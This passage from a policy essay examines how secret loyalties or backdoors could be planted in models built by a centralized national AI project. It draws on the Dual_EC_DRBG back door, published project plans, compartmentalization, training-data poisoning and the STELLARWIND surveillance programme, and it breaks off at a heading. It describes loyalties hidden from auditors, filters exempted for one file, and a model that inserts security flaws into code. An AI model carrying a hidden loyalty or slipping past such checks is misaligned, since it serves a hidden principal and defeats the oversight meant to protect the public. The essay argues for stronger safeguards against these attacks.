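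The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the computing power in the United States could increase its lead, and a country with a large lead can pause with less risk of falling behind. But China might centralize too, and do it faster. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than the companies it replaced. If politicians had justified the project as the way to beat China, they would also find it hard to explain why it should slow down when caution mattered most.

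Hadshar and Davidson call their text a rough research note and mainly conclude that it is "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would probably be bad on balance, because it would concentrate power. They say they could be wrong if only a single project can be made secure enough, if regulation would fail to restrain racing companies, or if China would lack the chips to respond. They could also be wrong if somebody designs a single project with dependable checks, although they have seen nothing very convincing. They put the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people do, and accept that the dangers of AI takeover or of spreading dangerous technologies could outweigh those of concentrated power.

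If we consider only secret loyalties, the case against a single project is stronger than their overall verdict suggests. Less racing would help only indirectly, and better security would mostly protect against outsiders. The four effects directly influence whether anyone would catch a loyalty planted by the people in charge, and how far it would spread if nobody did.

### A suspected back door in a US standard

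The history of one random number generator is a test of whether outside experts catch hidden flaws in government technology. Computers need unpredictable numbers to make encryption keys. In June 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard with four methods for producing them, including Dual_EC_DRBG. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes, had supplied that method. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) found no document published at the time that named the NSA as its source.

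The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. At each step, the generator has a secret number r. It calculates the point rQ and outputs most of that point's first coordinate. It then calculates the point rP and uses that point's first coordinate to start the next step.

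Shumow and Ferguson pointed out in *On the Possibility of a Back Door* that there must be some number e for which P = eQ. Anyone who knows e can reconstruct rQ from the output by guessing the missing digits, then multiply it by e. Because e × rQ = r × eQ = rP, the result reveals the generator's next internal state and all later output. Whoever chose the two points could easily have arranged to know e, and the standard did not explain where Q came from.

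Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked for Microsoft, presented this finding at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They needed only the specification, which NIST had published in full. They did not accuse NIST of planting a back door on purpose. That November the cryptographer Bruce Schneier publicized their finding in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* and advised people not to use the generator at all. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number, and kept Dual_EC_DRBG in the standard.

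On 5 September 2013, newspapers reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST then immediately advised against using the generator, but this was six years after the public warning. It removed the generator from its draft guidance on 21 April 2014 (NIST 2014) and completed the revised standard without it on 25 June 2015 (NIST 2015), almost eight years after the warning.

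Some people in the standards process had noticed the problem much earlier. Bernstein and colleagues reproduce an October 2004 exchange in which NIST cryptographer John Kelsey asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the method at a NIST workshop that July, replied that the NSA had rejected a safer way of generating Q and had forbidden him to discuss the idea publicly. According to Kelsey, Ferguson reported the attack in 2005 to the committee working on a parallel standard. Two participants from the company Certicom had discovered the attack by January of that year but apparently didn't report it.

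The calculation above is too generous because it counts any discovery as a success, and whoever finds a loyalty may not expose it. By 2005, people at more than one organization knew how the attack worked, and the standard came out anyway. A company that finds a flaw in a rival's model might also prefer to keep it secret.

An auditor with weaker AI than a national project could easily have to ask the project to explain its own models. Kelsey was in a similar position when he commented on a draft of the parallel standard. In his notes on the section covering methods like Dual_EC_DRBG, he wrote that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for someone else, perhaps from the NSA, to look it over.

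Having many suppliers didn't help much, because the vulnerable component came from one source. Dozens of commercial software libraries included the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, and vendors seeking federal certification for it had to use the NSA's elliptic-curve points. RSA Security made it the default in one of its products, and Reuters reported that the NSA had paid $10 million for this. When NIST lost confidence in the generator, it could tell users to switch to the three other methods in the same standard, but a government with a single AI supplier would have nothing to switch to.

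The case supports the claim that independent experts are valuable, but the conditions were unusually favourable to them. The entire method fitted into a short specification, where a mathematician could see that Q had no explanation. A model's weights contain no such line, and a classified project might not publish even the weights. The experts' suspicion was well founded, but it led to action only after a leak. And because nobody knows how many other back doors outsiders have missed, we can't infer from this case how often outsiders find them.

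### Designs between one project and many

Hadshar and Davidson suggest a project that does only pre-training and safety testing. It would have to share nearly state-of-the-art models with private companies, which would do the post-training and sell access. This would preserve a good deal of expertise outside the project and give auditors access to fairly strong AI. The companies' models could be used to check each other for anything that one company had added. But they would all share the same base model, so a loyalty already in it could reach every product and every monitor, much as the NSA's points reached every certified product. Different companies' post-training might weaken or expose the loyalty, though a careful attacker would plan for that.

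A related proposal from Hadshar and Davidson is meant to limit a leading developer's advantage by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would also help with auditing, because the buyers could examine the weights of a model closely related to the suspect one, which is much better access than only being able to query a competitor's product. They could still miss a loyalty added only to the best model.

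A single programme could also contain two rival teams with separate staff, code and computing power. If each team could fully examine the other's models, the programme would have two sets of experts with comparable AI, and each team's models could monitor the other's. In the earlier calculation, a second independent team raised the chance of discovery from 20% to 36%, the largest gain from any single addition. If the government used both teams' models, it would also have two suppliers. However, both teams would have the same director, and a director who can reassign staff, merge the teams or classify an awkward finding can stop them from checking each other independently.

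Hadshar and Davidson also describe an arrangement in which several competing projects need a central body's approval before they train significantly more capable AI. This avoids the worst of all four effects and gives the state a way to slow a race. But each lab would still be a separate target, and the approving body would need limits of its own, since it could use its power over training to demand the same hidden change from every lab.

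| Design | Too few independent experts | Auditors with weaker AI | No rival models as monitors | One supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pre-training project, many companies adapting its models | Partly remains | Partly remains | Remains for loyalties in the shared base | Remains for loyalties in the shared base |
| Two rival teams in one programme | Remains if the director can silence both | Mostly avoided if the teams keep pace and share access | Mostly avoided if they train separately | Reduced to two suppliers under one authority |
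| Several companies, with central approval for larger models | Avoided | Avoided unless one pulls far ahead | Avoided unless one pulls far ahead | Avoided if the government buys from several |

The table assumes that each design stays as its founders intended. Hadshar and Davidson warn that checks within a single project would depend on policy, whereas competing companies have to keep offering good products to survive. A director could ask for the second team's budget, or for permission to sell finished models directly, and each request might sound like a sensible way to save money. Either decision would be hard to reverse once the second team or the private companies had lost their staff.

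## What published plans for a national project provide

Whether a determined director could remove a second team or any other check depends largely on the project's charter, the statute, order or agreement that creates the project and fixes its powers. Four American proposals, none of them a draft charter, suggest what one might contain. The provisions that matter for secret loyalties are those that determine who could see the training data, who would direct and carry out the training, and who outside the project would review it. Most of the proposals were written out of concern about China, stolen weights or uncontrollable AI, so a gap in one may only mean that it was meant to solve a different problem.

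### Four plans and the dangers behind them

The shortest plan is a single recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. It calls for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that is "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". Its two specific actions for Congress are to give the executive branch money and broad authority for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to direct the Secretary of Defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which puts an order ahead of others in the queue.

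*IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), is more a prediction than a plan. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought start-ups couldn't protect superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) from Chinese spies, and that the start-ups' chief executives shouldn't command it.

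*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists to work out how the government could run such a project. It focuses mainly on the threat of Chinese espionage and sabotage, but a chapter on the chain of command argues that a project could meet all its other goals and still fail if the people in control abused their power.

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse wrote the most detailed plan. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development, and proposes seven features to make it safer if it does:

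1. Information escalation. Technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after set increases in computing power, and whenever a model shows certain dangerous capabilities. Staff also get a channel for dissent and protection as whistleblowers.
2. Pause protocols. The project sets thresholds of risk at which work must stop. Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run for a short time, and longer pauses need more senior approval.
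3. Board oversight. A board of experts has legal power to refuse the training or internal use of a model.
4. Audit and risk monitoring. One team checks whether the project follows its safety rules and whether the rules work. Another estimates the probability of a catastrophe at each stage.
5. A geopolitics division. This body tracks foreign AI programmes and prepares for crises.
6. A verification project. Researchers develop ways to check whether countries are keeping to a treaty that limits AI.
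7. An automated research plan. The project limits how much authority AI researchers have and how far they can speed up the work.

Hastings-Woodhouse designed these features to prevent loss of control and misuse. She says in a footnote that the concentration of power deserves serious thought but is outside her scope.

| Plan | Who may see the training data | Who staffs and directs training | Who outside the project reviews it |
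|---|---|---|---|
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Not addressed | Companies under contract to the executive branch | Not addressed |
| Situational Awareness | Not addressed | A few hundred vetted researchers, probably in a joint venture of companies and government | Congress, in a role left open, and perhaps allies |
| Harris and Harris | No rule in the chapter on the chain of command | AI companies' researchers, probably under Energy Department supervision | Government overseers who talk directly to researchers |
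| Hastings-Woodhouse | No specific rule, but the board gets the same access as on-site contractors | Technical teams, with board-approved limits on automated research | A board created by Congress, existing federal auditors and possibly a special inspector general |

Two bills from 2026 address related questions. The first, reported in PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department of AI* (2026), proposes almost the opposite of a national project. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. The bill has little chance in the current Congress. The second, reported in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), would move half the equity of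 certain AI companies into a government-managed fund. Like the wider debate over nationalization, it is mainly about ownership.

### Who would direct the training

All three plans that discuss staffing in any detail would rely heavily on the people who already train frontier models. Aschenbrenner imagined the leading laboratories merging "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) and working with the government much as Boeing does. The core team would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Harris and Harris asked officials in dozens of departments and agencies who should own the project, and concluded that the Department of Energy would probably have to. But most of the specialists they consulted, including some inside government, didn't think the government would run it well from day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore give the department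 general oversight of the project and closer oversight of security, control of the AI and the integrity of the chain of command.

Vetting might catch a researcher who works for a foreign government, but it would do little to stop a director from giving researchers improper orders. Harris and Harris see this problem more clearly than the commission or Aschenbrenner does. They warn that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. They also expect AI research agents to leave a laboratory's most advanced work under the control of a few people, or even one.

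Harris and Harris haven't worked out the rules that would prevent secret loyalties. They ask how many people should independently approve a major decision, which decisions count as major, and how a project could check the prompts given to its most dangerous models. Checking prompts matters a great deal here, because a director with an automated workforce would have to tell it to plant a loyalty. In a footnote, Harris and Harris suggest that nobody on the team should be able to query a highly persuasive AI alone. They want to protect the operator from the model, but the same rule would also let a second person see the operator's instructions.

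Hastings-Woodhouse proposes more controls on automation. The project's safety teams would write a plan for using AI systems as researchers, which the board would have to approve. The plan would set red lines on the authority that people may give to AI systems. She also wants a hard limit on how much those systems can accelerate research, because a 30-fold speed-up might require at least 30 times as many hours of human review.

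Such a limit would have hindered Dr Reeves, the fictional director who replaced his researchers with obedient AI systems, by keeping more people close to the work. The red lines would have helped less, since they restrict what an AI system may decide for itself. A system with no authority of its own can still alter training data on the director's orders. To stop Reeves, the plan would also need a rule that no one can command the automated researchers alone.

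### Who could see the training data

None of the plans gives anyone outside the project an explicit right to inspect the training data. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan comes closest, as it would give her proposed board the same access to data centres, information and personnel as contractors who work on site. How useful that access is depends on what the contractors can see, and in a compartmentalized project each might see very little. A charter could make the board's access clear by listing the training data and code among the things it may examine.

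Her proposed inspector general might also be able to get the training data. A 1978 law lets federal inspectors general read their agency's records and subpoena information. Those powers would probably cover training data, but inspectors would need to know what to ask for, and the project would need to have kept the data.

Harris and Harris would rely more on conversation, with the oversight team talking directly and constantly to the technical researchers. They had heard complaints from dozens of people in government and at the laboratories that company policy teams filter what officials hear. They would also give researchers a duty to report problems and protect those who did. A researcher who had prepared a strange set of training examples could then mention it to someone other than the director. But researchers can report only what they notice, and they will notice less if AI systems prepare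 most of the data.

Most of the regular reports in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would also miss a secret loyalty, because they concern capabilities. For example, a team might have to report that a model can help design a biological weapon or escape its training environment. A model that quietly favours a minister may have no unusual ability, so tests for such capabilities might not reveal its loyalty.

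### The board, the auditors and Congress

Hastings-Woodhouse's board is the strongest outside check in the four plans. Congress would create it by statute, and its members would be civilians with technical expertise. She suggests choosing them roughly as the United States chooses members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The President appoints up to five experts to that board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. The Energy Department has to let the nuclear board into its facilities and respond to its recommendations but can reject them, whereas the AGI board's decisions would be binding.

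The technical teams would have to bring the board a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a model is safe for a particular use. They would do this before pre-training, after pre-training, before using the model internally, and before giving it wider permissions. The board would have to approve each step by a supermajority. This timetable suits the problem well because the board would vote again after post-training, before the project could use the finished model to help build the next one.

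The board might still approve a secretly loyal model. The technical teams write the safety case, and one of those teams may have planted the loyalty. Hastings-Woodhouse would choose board members for their knowledge of loss of control and serious misuse, and limit them as far as possible to technical safety questions. A hidden goal should count as one, but she doesn't require evidence about whom a model serves. She mentions power concentration as a risk for which the board might set a threshold, but her example is a project that tolerates more of this risk than of irreversible loss of control.

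Her internal audit team has a better chance of noticing signs of a secret loyalty. It would check that staff follow the rules, attack the project's alignment methods, and look for models that only appear safe. It could also supply members for a three-person panel that hears staff complaints, and a representative could speak for a complainant who wanted to stay anonymous. If the auditors were ordinary employees, they would depend on the director for their jobs. She suggests that the government could instead appoint a special inspector general, as it did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. She thinks existing federal auditors could help, but doubts that they have enough technical expertise.

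Aschenbrenner would rely more on existing institutions. In Situational Awareness, he argues that courts, laws and norms such as generals refusing illegal orders have restrained the American state for centuries, while AI companies' special governance arrangements failed the first time they were tested. He notes that Congress, and even the Vice President, didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials.

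A general's refusal to take part in a coup matters because coups have always needed people. But Aschenbrenner himself says that the head of a private AI company might be able to overthrow the government without help from the staff, because AI would have replaced most of them. A government director with the same systems would need just as little help. Aschenbrenner leaves the design of the checks open and complains that hardly anyone has worked on it.

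The commissioners said nothing about oversight of their AGI program, although in the same set of key recommendations they asked that Congress receive all relevant information about certain export licences within 30 days. Congress could therefore follow their advice exactly and still give the executive branch a project with no special checks. The omission doesn't mean that the commissioners opposed oversight, because a one-paragraph recommendation leaves most of the drafting to legislators.

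Harris and Harris recommend "no-year" funding, which lets a project keep unspent money after the fiscal year ends, so that budget disputes can't freeze its work. They acknowledge that Congress would give up some of its power over the budget. That would weaken an important existing check, because threatening to withhold money may be one of the few things legislators can do about a project whose details they can't discuss in public.

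### When the official who receives the reports is the principal

In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, reports of dangerous capabilities go to the board, to nominated officials in the executive branch, and to the audit and risk-monitoring teams. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to rush urgent intelligence to the President and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. The President should hear quickly if a model is about to escape or a foreign power is about to attack.

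Suppose the President is the principal, and an engineer reports that a model behaves oddly whenever the President's name comes up. The President hears about this as soon as the board does, and also learns which behavior raised suspicion. An aide could then have the project retrain the model to hide that behavior, move the engineer to other work, or restrict access to the report on security grounds.

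The plan does offer some protection. The President couldn't simply suppress the report, because the board and the auditors would already have it. The engineer could also halt the training run immediately, and the board would make the final decision on whether to resume it. However, the President would have appointed the board's members. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests that the National Security Agency operate the emergency system. That agency is part of the executive branch, and in the 1979 version of CRITIC, only the agency could forward a message to the final recipients.

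Two changes would make this route safer. Reports of tampering or hidden goals could go to legislators from more than one party at the same time as to the executive, and the system could leave out anyone a report names as the possible principal. If the suspicion were wrong, leaving that person out might keep a President from learning of a real emergency. The exclusion could therefore apply only to evidence of a loyalty, while warnings about immediate physical danger still go to everyone.

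Hastings-Woodhouse deals with internal power grabs in another part of the plan, which lists an "internal coup" as the last of five crises the geopolitics division should prepare for, after a US pause, threats of war, Chinese AGI and stolen weights. She says the response might require emergency shutdowns or military intervention. Preparing for this is useful, but the response depends on someone noticing the attempt, and a secret loyalty might stay hidden until the plotters act. The division also focuses mainly on foreign states and would have no particular reason to examine the project's own training runs.

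### Forethought's four conditions

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* advises against a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and sets four conditions for a government that goes ahead anyway.

The first is limited centralization. Forethought prefers partnerships with companies to nationalization, and wants several organizations to be able to sell access to the systems the project trains. The commission, Aschenbrenner and the Harrises all give companies a large role. But Aschenbrenner's partnership would merge the laboratories, which could leave no domestic rival able to examine the project's models. Letting several organizations sell access would probably spread power more than keeping the project formally private.

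The second condition is oversight by several government bodies, including legislative committees and courts, and ideally by allied nations. The board and auditors that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would meet part of this condition. Aschenbrenner wants a coalition of democracies and thinks it would provide useful checks, but he doesn't say what the allies could inspect. None of the four plans gives the courts a specific role.

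Third, there should be formal rules for how people can use the AI. The AI should follow the law and not serve the political gain of an individual or party, and several actors should have access to the most advanced capabilities. None of the four plans contains such rules, and Hastings-Woodhouse deliberately keeps her board away from decisions about strategic use. A rule against partisan use would give auditors a public standard to test a model against and give staff a clear reason to refuse an order, though it wouldn't stop someone from secretly planting a loyalty.

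The last condition is that senior officials check one another, so that no individual can decide too much alone. The Harrises raise this directly when they ask about independent approval. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would partly provide such a check on decisions to train or use a model, but the plan doesn't specify who can change the training data between board votes.

The conditions are brief and omit how many officials must agree and what happens if a president dismisses the ones who object. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power, but expects that no one person could remove some of them, including government oversight. It also wants a centralized project to follow its general advice to AI developers, which is more specific about training. Under that advice, auditors should see the training data and ideally the code behind it, and different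 human teams should control different stages of development even after AI can do all the work. A legislature that copied only the four conditions into a charter would omit both recommendations.

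## How secrecy against foreign spies can hide tampering from inside

A national AGI project would have good reason to limit what each person knows, because foreign intelligence services would be trying to recruit its staff. But those limits would also determine who could notice a change to the data or the weights, and the project's controllers would usually set the limits. Giving auditors the right to see the training data would offer little protection against tampering if the controllers decide which auditors get clearance.

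### How a secret programme divides knowledge

In the United States, a security clearance only makes someone eligible to see classified information. They also need a work-related reason, known as a need to know, and the people who run the work usually decide whether they have one. For the most sensitive work, officials create a compartment or a special access programme, which has its own list of names and often its own rooms and computers. According to the inspectors general's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), being "read into" such a programme generally means getting approval and a briefing, and signing a nondisclosure agreement. A colleague with the same clearance may not know that the programme exists. Dividing secret work in this way is called compartmentalization.

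The NSA inspector general's *Review of the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a working draft that leaked in 2013, also describes two levels of access. One let people know that the programme existed, and the other let them see whom it targeted. Every quarter, security staff checked that each person still needed access. Anyone who changed jobs had to justify their access again or leave the programme.

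The executive branch can also limit which members of Congress it informs. For the most sensitive covert actions, a president may tell only the "Gang of Eight", meaning the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member from each party on the two intelligence committees. The Secretary of Defense can also limit reports on certain special access programmes to the senior members of the defence committees. These legislators generally can't take what they hear to an outside expert. If a director told them that a model had passed its alignment audit, most of them would have no way to tell whether the audit was any good.

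Suppose someone in a national project adds a few hundred training examples that favour a minister. The only one who knows their purpose may be the trusted engineer or obedient AI system that prepared them. The staff who assemble the data see one more restricted file, which they may not have permission to open. The engineers who run the training see the model learning normally. The evaluators haven't seen the file, so they have no reason to ask the model about the minister. The security office can see that an authorized person added something, but not whether it was appropriate.

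Several people have now seen part of the change, and none of them knows enough to be suspicious. The file would also be easy to miss. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. A secret loyalty might need more documents, but they would probably still be a tiny share of the data.

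A change to the weights could go unnoticed in a similar way. Before deploying a model, staff can check that its weights match an approved checkpoint. This would catch an outsider who had swapped in a different model, but the weights would also match if the controllers had approved a checkpoint that was already loyal to the minister.

The people who control the access list can also use it to quietly shut out anyone who becomes curious. Instead of dismissing an engineer who asks about the restricted file, they can decide that the engineer no longer needs to know about that part of the work, which looks like ordinary security practice.

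### Confidentiality and integrity

Security specialists distinguish between confidentiality (secrets don't leak) and integrity (nobody has improperly altered anything). Banerjee and Aarne apply the distinction to AI, where theft of a model's weights is a failure of confidentiality and a backdoor or secret loyalty is a failure of integrity. They think integrity has had too little attention, and note that there is no integrity equivalent of the RAND Corporation's detailed framework for protecting weights from theft.

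Confidentiality is mainly about who can read something, and integrity about who can change it. An election count has little confidentiality but can have excellent integrity, because observers from every party watch and none of them may touch the ballots. If one official counted the ballots alone in a locked room, the count would be confidential, but outsiders would have to take the official's word for the result.

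Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". The word "secret" matters in a national project because a director may have the authority to approve any change to the training data. A secret loyalty that the director ordered might then be authorized. It would still violate integrity under this definition, but a security system that checks only for authorization would let it through.

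Some common security measures protect both confidentiality and integrity. Others protect secrets by reducing the number of people who could notice tampering.

| Measure | Effect on theft and leaks | Effect on tampering from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Fewer people can copy the weights or data | Fewer people can change them, provided the limits also bind the controllers |
| Logging | Investigators can see who copied what | Investigators can see who changed what, provided the controllers can't edit or withhold the logs |
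| Multi-party approval | A single spy can't export the weights | A single person can't alter the data, provided the other approvers are free to refuse |
| Smaller teams | Foreign agencies have fewer people to recruit | Fewer people might notice a change or object to it |
| Siloed data | A spy learns about only one part of the work | Few people, or none, can compare the training data with the finished model |

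Secrecy can sometimes protect integrity. AI developers use automatic filters to remove malicious text from training data, and an attacker who knows how the filters work can write text that gets past them. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping the filters secret and dividing them among several teams, so that no ordinary insider understands them all. They acknowledge in a footnote that this slows the work and concentrates power in the few researchers who know the whole system. In a national project, those researchers might all report to the director.

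Siloed data could also rule out a promising test. In his own essay on AI integrity, Banerjee suggests that if developers could be sure nobody had tampered with their record of the training data, they could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. This might expose both a backdoor and its trigger. The test would be expensive, and developers might need to know roughly what kind of misbehaviour to look for. It would also require a team with access to both the complete data and the model, which strict compartmentalization is meant to prevent.

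### How far these measures work against a director

Banerjee and Aarne consider four kinds of attacker: foreign states, insiders, terrorist organizations, and misaligned AI systems. They think foreign states are the most likely to attack, and rate insiders and terrorist organizations as moderately likely.

Most of the insiders they describe are employees whom a foreign agency has recruited or who have a grievance or political cause. But like Forethought, they single out executives, who can often override security controls. They add that executives may influence the internal review, and cite Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen as warnings about concentrated power without accountability. A government director would have similar advantages.

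Their measures would work much better against a rogue engineer than against such a director. They want several people to approve any change to a dataset, and storage that prevents anyone from rewriting the data afterwards. An engineer acting alone would have trouble getting past both. But a director might choose the approvers, tell them that the purpose of a new file is classified, and have them add it through the normal process. The storage system would then preserve the tampered data, which could help a later investigator only if they had permission to read it.

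Another proposed measure is to plant samples of known malicious data and see whether the filters catch them. This would expose a general weakening of the filters, but it wouldn't reveal that the director had exempted one file from filtering unless the testers also checked the exemptions.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend policies that rely on the government as a defender. They want intelligence agencies to test AI companies' security, NIST to write voluntary frameworks, and the Department of Homeland Security to help companies and agencies share threat information. This makes sense when the attacker is China and the developer is a private company, but in a national project the people running the tests might answer to the principal.

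### STELLARWIND

The secret US surveillance programme with the cover name STELLARWIND is an example of a programme in which the people responsible also controlled who could review it. On 4 October 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept certain international communications without a court order and to collect records of telephone calls and internet messages in bulk. He renewed the programme about every 45 days, and the last authorization expired in February 2007.

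The inspectors general of five agencies (2009) reviewed the programme in an unclassified report and a much longer classified one, which the government partly released in April 2015 after *The New York Times* sued. Both reports discuss the access list at length. Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, said the President personally decided every request to admit someone without an operational role. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, could admit operational staff from his own agency, the FBI and the CIA, but he needed White House approval to admit legislators, judges or the NSA's own inspector general.

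| Person or group | When they learned officially of the programme |
|---|---|
| John Ashcroft, the Attorney General | The day he certified the first authorization |
| John Yoo, a deputy in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | October 2001 |
| Four leaders of the congressional intelligence committees | 25 October 2001 |
| The presiding judge of the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance | 31 January 2002 |
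| The NSA's inspector general | August 2002 |
| Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel | November 2003 |
| Justice Department lawyers who prosecuted terrorism cases | From mid-2004 |
| The surveillance court's other judges | From January 2006, after the press had revealed part of the programme |
| Jay Bybee, Yoo's supervisor, and Larry Thompson, the Deputy Attorney General | Never while in those posts |

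The NSA inspector general counted 3,033 people who had received access to the programme by January 2007, including 1,936 at the NSA and only 64 at the Justice Department. More than 500 people had access by June 2002, but for the programme's first year and a half, Yoo was the only lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel who could assess its legality. The office normally has several lawyers check its opinions. Bybee, who was responsible for the office's opinions, learned from the press that Yoo had been writing opinions on the programme.

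James Baker, the Justice Department official who dealt with the surveillance court, got access to the programme only after he came across "strange, unattributed" language that pointed to its existence. Until March 2004 he was the only person in his office who knew about it. He had to ask colleagues to change their applications to the court without telling them why, and he regularly told them they didn't have to sign anything that made them uncomfortable.

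Some of those who carried out the programme didn't know its exact terms either. David Addington, the Vice President's counsel, drafted the authorizations and delivered them to the NSA himself. He refused to let NSA operational staff read them, including the manager who approved targets for interception. The NSA inspector general found that this secrecy was a primary cause of two early violations, because staff had unknowingly broken rules they weren't allowed to see. On the inspector general's recommendation, Hayden began sending key managers letters explaining the terms.

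The NSA's lawyers never saw the original legal opinion. When the agency's general counsel asked for it, Addington read him only a few paragraphs over a secure telephone line. When the inspector general and another NSA lawyer asked in December 2003, Addington refused again. The lawyers and the inspector general said they could do their jobs without it because they had judged the programme's legality for themselves. But the inspector general found it "strange" to have to run a legally doubtful programme without knowing the legal theory behind it.

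In February 2003 the inspector general learned that the agency hadn't reported some violations to the usual overseers, because none of them had clearance to read the report. The agency then began reporting violations to the President's counsel. This was an improvement, but the counsel worked for the President, who had ordered the programme.

### How the access list delayed a challenge

The legal challenge came after Yoo left in May 2003 and the White House chose another Justice Department lawyer, Patrick Philbin, to replace him as the Attorney General's adviser on the programme. By August Philbin had told Ashcroft that there were problems with the legal analysis, though he thought the conclusions were probably right. Yoo had argued that the surveillance statute didn't restrict the President in wartime, but hadn't mentioned its exception for the first 15 days after Congress declares war.

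Philbin pressed for Goldsmith to have access too, and Addington said Philbin would have to justify the request. Goldsmith joined in November and shared Philbin's concerns. In December he asked the White House to give access to James Comey, the new Deputy Attorney General. Addington and Gonzales "bristled", according to his notes, but eventually agreed. The three lawyers concluded that Yoo's opinions didn't accurately describe some of what the NSA was doing, and so couldn't justify it.

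When the authorization was about to expire in March 2004, Ashcroft was in intensive care and Comey was acting in his place. Comey refused to certify the programme unless the White House changed it. Gonzales and the President's chief of staff went to the hospital to ask Ashcroft to sign, but he told them that Comey now had the authority. The next day the President renewed the programme with Gonzales's certification instead. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, considered resigning. On 17 March the President decided to drop the activities the department thought illegal, and the NSA stopped its bulk collection of internet records on 26 March.

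The first serious legal objection therefore came about 22 months after the programme began, but only a few months after a second lawyer had a chance to study it. The Justice Department's inspector general called the reliance on Yoo alone "extraordinary and inappropriate" and concluded that the White House's tight control of access had undermined the department's ability to review the programme. No one can know whether more lawyers would have objected in 2001, when fear of another attack was at its height, but they could at least have checked Yoo's work.

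Access to the programme wasn't enough for effective oversight. Ashcroft certified it for more than two years and later wrote that he had misunderstood some of the activities he was approving. He had unsuccessfully asked the White House to give access to his deputy and chief of staff, who might have helped. The presiding judge of the surveillance court could read a legal memorandum at the White House but not keep it to study. Hayden and his successor held about 49 briefings for legislators and their staff, 17 of them before the press revealed the programme in December 2005, and Hayden said that nobody suggested stopping it. Some of the legislators later disputed Gonzales's claim that they had agreed at an emergency meeting in March 2004 that the programme should continue.

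STELLARWIND was not an attempt to seize power. The NSA's inspector general found no intentional misuse, and the surveillance court later approved much of the same collection. A director hiding a secret loyalty would have more to fear from reviewers than the Bush White House did, and would probably try harder to keep them out. A secret loyalty would also be much harder to detect than the flaws in Yoo's opinions or the one in Dual_EC_DRBG. Delaying review could do even more harm if the model were helping to train its successors in the meantime.

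### The argument over training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against this kind of secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expected that a company that had built AGI would by default hide it for some months, and that only its leaders, security staff and a few internal teams would know what it could do. He thought this would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, because too few experts could examine the evidence and challenge the company's plans. He also thought it would concentrate power, because a handful of people could use the AI before the public or most of the government knew it existed.

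Kokotajlo was mainly writing about companies. His argument is stronger for a classified project, where an employee who told outside experts about the AI could go to prison.

The argument for strong secrecy is that without it, foreign states could steal the weights and train their own loyalties into the copy, or use what they learned to tamper with the original. Banerjee and Aarne imagine such tampering in 2028. Chinese operatives steal several engineers' credentials, work out how a company filters its training data, and fill public code repositories with malicious examples that the filters will miss. The company's next coding model then inserts security flaws into American software. Nobody discovers this for nine months, by which time banks and government agencies depend on the code. But Banerjee doubts that such an active backdoor would go unnoticed, and thinks one that responds only to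 an obscure phrase is more plausible.

Both sides are right about different information. The weights and the details of the filters are valuable to a spy, and publishing them would do little to answer Kokotajlo's concerns. Information about what the AI can do, whom its specification requires it to obey, and why its developers think it is safe would help critics much more than it would help someone trying to steal or poison the model. A government could publish most of this. It might fear that revealing the AI's capabilities would make rivals speed up, but it would struggle to hide the existence of such a large project from them anyway.

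This kind of openness still wouldn't reveal a secret loyalty, since whoever instilled it would leave it out of the published specification. Someone independent would have to examine the secret material as well.

### Designs that protect both

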